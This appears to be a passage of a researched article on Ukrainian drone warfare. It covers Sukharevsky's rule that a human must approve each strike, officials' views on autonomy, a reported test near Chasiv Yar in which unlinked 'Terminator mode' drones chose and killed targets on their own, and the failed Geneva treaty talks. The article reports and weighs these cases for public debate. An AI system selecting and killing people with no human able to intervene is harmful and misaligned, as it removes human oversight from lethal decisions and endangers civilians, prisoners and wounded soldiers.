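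The reason for requiring a human decision affects how long the rule should last. If the reason is that software makes too many mistakes, the case for the rule weakens as the software improves, and might disappear once the software makes fewer mistakes than tired pilots do. Someone who thinks it wrong for a machine to decide to kill would keep the rule however accurate the machine became. CSIS says the human role in Ukraine could shift towards higher-level supervision.

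### Swarms against swarms

In April 2025, weeks after the Reuters article, Sukharevsky predicted that in any future major war, one swarm of drones would fight another while humans only observed and adjusted. This forecast is hard to reconcile with his rule. It also reached English readers as a paraphrase, in dev.ua's summary of his interview with the news site RBC-Ukraine (РБК-Україна).

Read literally, it puts humans on the loop at most, because someone who only observes and adjusts does not approve each strike. A person would hardly have time to approve them all. If two swarms of 20 drones start 1 kilometre apart and each flies towards the other at 100 km/h, they meet in 18 seconds, which gives one person less than a second to approve each of 20 attacks.

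The simplest explanation is that the rule applied to the drones of 2025 and the forecast to a later war. CSIS found that Ukrainian swarming had only reached small-scale experiments. Rozouvan, in *Still significant limits on UAV swarms*, quotes Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, head of Ukraine's electronic warfare directorate, as saying that Russia could launch many drones at once but had not achieved swarming either. The forecast was not unusual among Ukrainian commanders. Romaniuk and Lozovenko (2024), in *Ukraine's Navy Commander says drones can't replace ships in war*, report that the navy's commander, Vice Admiral Oleksii Neizhpapa, had already predicted a "war of drones against drones".

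The drones in Sukharevsky's forecast attack other drones, and letting software shoot down a machine is a much smaller step than letting it choose a person to kill. The American directive makes a similar distinction. It waives senior review for some supervised autonomous weapons that defend people, bases or vehicles, including drones, as long as they target objects, not people.

"Adjust" may mean more here than it usually does in English. In his 2024 interview with Ukrinform, Sukharevsky spoke of using drones to adjust fire, which in artillery means watching where the shells land and telling the gunners how to correct their aim. If he meant the word in that sense, people would still direct the swarm towards its targets but would not approve every hit. dev.ua's one-sentence summary is too short to show whether he did.

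The difficulty returns once one swarm wins, because the surviving drones would presumably go on to attack soldiers. If Sukharevsky held his rule as a moral principle, he was predicting a war in which armies might well break it. If his reason was the one Bondar heard, he was consistent, and expected people to be less involved in the decision to strike as the software became reliable.

He gave no date for that war. In June 2026 the defence ministry's AI centre still described its approach as "human in the loop", according to LB.ua. But Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026) reported the same month that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers in a test. In October, RBC-Ukraine's *Рік до війни без людей?* (2026), an article about a warning from Zelenskyy, discussed the possibility that AI would take over battlefield decisions within months.

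## The debate on AI-enabled weapons since his interview

When other outlets covered the Reuters interview in March 2025, they gave little space to Sukharevsky's rule that a human must decide to strike. They focused on his warning that "not a single NATO army is ready to resist the cascade of drones". Militarnyi's *Ukraine’s Unmanned Systems Forces Commander*, RBC-Ukraine's *NATO armies are not ready for modern warfare* and dev.ua's article all took their headlines from it.

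The warning was partly about money. Sukharevsky called it "elementary mathematics" to compare the price of a Shahed, a long-range drone Russia uses against Ukraine, with the price of the missile that shoots it down and the ship or plane that fires the missile. According to RBC-Ukraine, a Shahed costs tens of thousands of dollars, while an interceptor missile usually costs hundreds of thousands or millions. If the drone costs $50,000 and the missile $1 million, the defender spends 20 times as much as the attacker. Some European members of NATO were raising their defence budgets at the time, which probably helps explain the headlines.

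News outlets reported his remarks on AI less accurately. RBC-Ukraine gave his estimate of how many units used AI guidance but left out the rule. Militarnyi included the rule but wrote that half of Ukraine's drones used AI guidance, a far larger claim than his estimate of half of frontline drone units.

There is no good evidence that these remarks influenced the later debate. CSIS's paper on autonomy cites Sukharevsky, but only on Ukraine's jamming of its own drones. The officials who have since taken similar positions do not mention him in the interviews and speeches described below. They did not need to take the rule of keeping a human in the loop from him, because it was already normal practice in Ukrainian units.

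### Ukrainian officials on full autonomy

Valerii Zaluzhnyi, a former commander-in-chief, predicted in remarks that Euromaidan Press quoted in 2025 that human involvement would be "fully or partially removed" from drone control and decisions about engaging targets by 2027. He thought the resulting war would be "totally ruthless". He also argued that Ukraine lacked the people and money for a large-scale war and had to make up for the shortage with technology.

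Both men could be right, because Zaluzhnyi was predicting what armies would do and Sukharevsky was saying what they should do. The prediction is also hard to test because "partially" could mean so many things. By then, Ukrainian forces had flown more than a hundred missions with Swarmer's software, which lets a group of drones decide which of them strikes first. That arguably already removes people from part of the decision.

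If he meant that drones would routinely choose their own targets, the prediction looks early. Activists at the UN talks in November 2026 said that drones able to strike independently had appeared in a few conflicts but were not widely used (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). One of those cases may be Russian. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a drone with an autonomous AI system killed three people in July. Experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop.

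A remark by Max Makarchuk of Brave1 is a more concrete challenge to Sukharevsky's rule. He told Euromaidan Press that Brave1 was already working on the assumption that pilots at the front would soon have no connection to their drones. A pilot without a video link cannot mark a target. A person would still decide, but only before launch, and could approve at most an area to search or a type of target, rather than a strike on a particular truck.

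Danylo Tsvok (spelled Tsvyok by LB.ua), head of the AI centre that the defence ministry set up in March 2026, has publicly discussed when that might be acceptable. In April he told AP (2026) that "the future belongs to autonomous systems" but that the aim was efficiency on the battlefield, not 100% autonomy. He expected that tightly integrated hardware and software could secure front lines within three to five years.

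In June he told LB.ua that the question was in which scenarios, and at what level of risk, full automation was permissible. As an example, he said a gun turret may fire by itself if the enemy is advancing from a known direction, the turret can recognise any object, and its owners are absolutely certain that none of their own troops are in front of it. Where civilians might be present, he said, the difficulty is managing the risk to them.

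This is an exception to Sukharevsky's rule, because a person switches the turret on but does not decide whether to fire at a man who then walks into view. Tsvok's conditions deal with the mistake Bondar described, in which software took a Ukrainian soldier for a Russian, by ensuring that no Ukrainians are in the area. They do not deal with Russians who are wounded or trying to surrender. The laws of war protect these soldiers, so the turret would have to recognise them too. Tsvok presented the example as a possibility, not as the centre's current approach.

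Brigadier General Andrii Lebedenko, a deputy commander-in-chief, opposes the rule less strongly than his remarks at the Drone Autonomy 2026 event in Lviv suggest. He said there that the future of the battlefield depended on automated decision-making, according to Ukrinform's *Battlefield future depends on full system integration and decision automation* (2026). His example was the air defence of Kharkiv, which is so close to the Russian border that there is very little time to destroy an incoming drone after detecting it. No single radar can detect every drone, and in a large raid people struggle to identify the targets, rank them and pick a weapon for each. Lebedenko wanted software to combine the data from all the sensors and assign a weapon to each target. He said that existing systems already filtered out up to half of the false targets.

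Lebedenko's example does not commit him to letting software choose which soldiers to kill, because the targets are aircraft with nobody on board and he described the purpose as helping humans decide quickly. A wrong decision would mostly waste an interceptor, though it could do far worse if the software mistook a crewed aircraft for a drone. Ukrainian automation seems to have gone furthest in air defence. According to LB.ua, the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that one developer had automated 95% of the process of intercepting Shaheds.

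### The reported test near Chasiv Yar

New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*, by Matthew Sparkes, described a case on 10 June 2026 in which software may have done that. The article relied on Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone manufacturer Aero Center, who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy.

Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) gives Kokhanovskyy's account. Around two years earlier, ten quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in what he called Terminator mode, searching for and attacking targets. Nobody could watch or intervene. "There is no connection to the drone at all," he said, and "everything it sees will be killed." Crews later inspected the area with piloted drones and concluded that the attack had killed "a couple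 of soldiers" and destroyed one truck.

If the account is true, the test broke the rule that Sukharevsky later gave Reuters. Reuters was describing pilots who select a target. In the test, somebody decided to attack an area and launched the drones, but nobody selected the targets within it. An order to destroy whatever is in an area includes any civilian, prisoner or wounded man there.

The evidence is thin, though. Kokhanovskyy makes drones and has a commercial interest in a dramatic story about them. He says there was no video of the attack, so the claim rests on what other drones found later. Chasiv Yar was under heavy attack from both sides in 2024, so something else could have killed the two people and wrecked the truck. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, and Gerald Mako, a Cambridge researcher, writes in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill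 in Ukraine* (2026) that it is unlikely to.

The closest thing to an official reply came from a Ukrainian commander. According to Билык, he said that his own pilots used only semi-autonomous systems in which people made the key decisions, and that the military took great care to avoid civilian casualties. This doesn't contradict Kokhanovskyy, who was describing a single test, not normal practice.

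The result also doesn't make the method look very effective. Kokhanovskyy said of the mode that "we just launch it and we know everything will be dead", yet ten drones hit at most three targets, though there may have been nothing else in the area to hit. According to Tom's Hardware, one academic concluded that the attack must have shown the military value of keeping humans in the loop, presumably because nobody seems to have repeated it. The risk of hitting Ukrainian troops would be an equally good reason not to repeat it.

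Sukharevsky was responsible for unmanned systems in mid-2024, but no source found links him to the test. It could have gone ahead without him, since he said in February 2024 that individual pilots and units were running their own pilot projects. Even if he approved the test, he may not yet have adopted his rule, which is on record only from 2025.

The date isn't certain either. Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets* also cites Kokhanovskyy as saying the test happened about two years earlier, but places it during the Ukrainian counteroffensive, which took place in 2023, before Sukharevsky took charge of unmanned systems.

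### The case for wider autonomy and the case for a treaty

Roman Svitan, a Ukrainian military expert and flight instructor, defended the Terminator mode to Komersant Ukrainian. At long range, he said, the operator often cannot see the target because the curve of the earth blocks the radio signal or the enemy is jamming it. The software then takes over and decides what to attack. In his view this puts Ukrainian troops at no risk, since the drone switches modes far beyond their positions and no longer has the battery charge to fly back. Another expert, Konstantin Kryvolap, conceded that giving AI the power to use force would make no sense in peacetime, but argued that in wartime it allows strikes that jamming would otherwise prevent.

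The argument about the battery is a good one for soldiers behind the drone, but it doesn't apply to a Ukrainian reconnaissance team ahead of it or to civilians. Svitan's description also differs from Kokhanovskyy's, because people switched the mode on deliberately in the reported test, while in Svitan's version losing the link switches it on. A Russian jammer could therefore turn a piloted drone into one that picks its own targets, at a moment no Ukrainian had chosen.

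Nicole van Rooijen, director of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, wants binding international limits. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports her argument that armies are already using autonomous weapons technology and that every delay in making law endangers civilians. Supporters of a treaty can also cite Mako, who explains in Small Wars Journal why responsibility becomes hard to trace when no person has chosen the target. The engineer, the manufacturer, the commander and the state can each blame another. A drone without a data link may leave no video or operator's log, so investigators cannot easily check whether an attack was lawful. In Kokhanovskyy's account, for example, even the people who launched the drones had to send others to find out what the drones had done.

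Mako does not call for a ban, which he thinks adversaries might ignore or evade. He wants the United States to press for international standards on testing and accountability, with a human still in the chain of decisions to kill. But he also points out that a software update can greatly expand what a weapon does a week after an army buys it, which complicates both his proposal and a treaty. An update could enable a quadcopter that follows a marked truck to hunt for trucks by itself, and an inspector who examined only the airframe would not see the change.

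### What Ukraine prohibits

Ukraine's official position is close to Sukharevsky's. According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine says it does not field systems that select and engage targets without human involvement, and it has supported resolutions stressing the human role in the use of force. Mako reports that Ukraine also "prohibits the use of AI during the final stage of target interception".

That last statement cannot be right as worded. Terminal guidance is itself a use of AI in the final stage, and Tsvok counts it and interceptor drones among AI's successes. The ban Mako describes would outlaw much of what the defence ministry's own AI centre promotes.

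Tom's Hardware describes a narrower ban, on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of humans. This version is much more plausible. It allows a drone to follow a truck the pilot has marked or to ram a Shahed, but forbids what Kokhanovskyy says happened near Chasiv Yar. Mako probably shortened a rule of this kind and left out its key qualifiers.

It is unclear what kind of rule the ban is. Neither article cites a law or an order, and Bondar told Nover that Ukraine had no regulation limiting military AI. Both accounts could be true if the ban is a policy or an internal military instruction, or if Ukraine adopted it after she spoke. According to Tom's Hardware, officials at the press event said the government was discussing with defence companies whether to relax the rules. A policy would be easier to relax than a law, and outsiders would be less likely to notice the change.

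### The talks in Geneva

An international treaty would be harder to relax, but the attempt to start negotiating one failed on 21 November 2026 at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This UN-backed agreement has 128 parties, including Ukraine, and they decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They have agreed on no new weapons law in 30 years, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays The Guardian's reporting.

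More than 100 states wanted new law. Seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating a binding treaty within a year. Løvold writes that early in the week a clear majority supported a slower proposal, for a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all its main provisions were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording.

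The supporters then made concessions through Friday night. At about two in the morning, the draft no longer promised a treaty and promised only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, the draft used "elaborate" instead and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions. The conference adopted this weaker text shortly before five. In it, the conference asks states to elaborate an instrument by 2028, but that instrument may have no legal force.

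Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and in his headline he blames both the United States and Russia. He says both weakened the text, but the only objections he reports from the last hours are Russia's. ABC News confirms the outcome and reports a more favorable view from Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, who called the agreement a "significant achievement", though she allowed that the glass might be half empty. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had agreed to keep talking for a fourteenth year while the weapons were already in use.

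Because the convention requires consensus, Russia can veto any binding version of the rule Ukraine says it follows. Løvold concludes that states which want such a law must now pursue it outside the convention. They could do that without Russia's consent, but the treaty would not bind Russia unless it joined. If Ukraine joined and Russia did not, Ukrainian commanders would have to follow limits that the army jamming their drones had not accepted.
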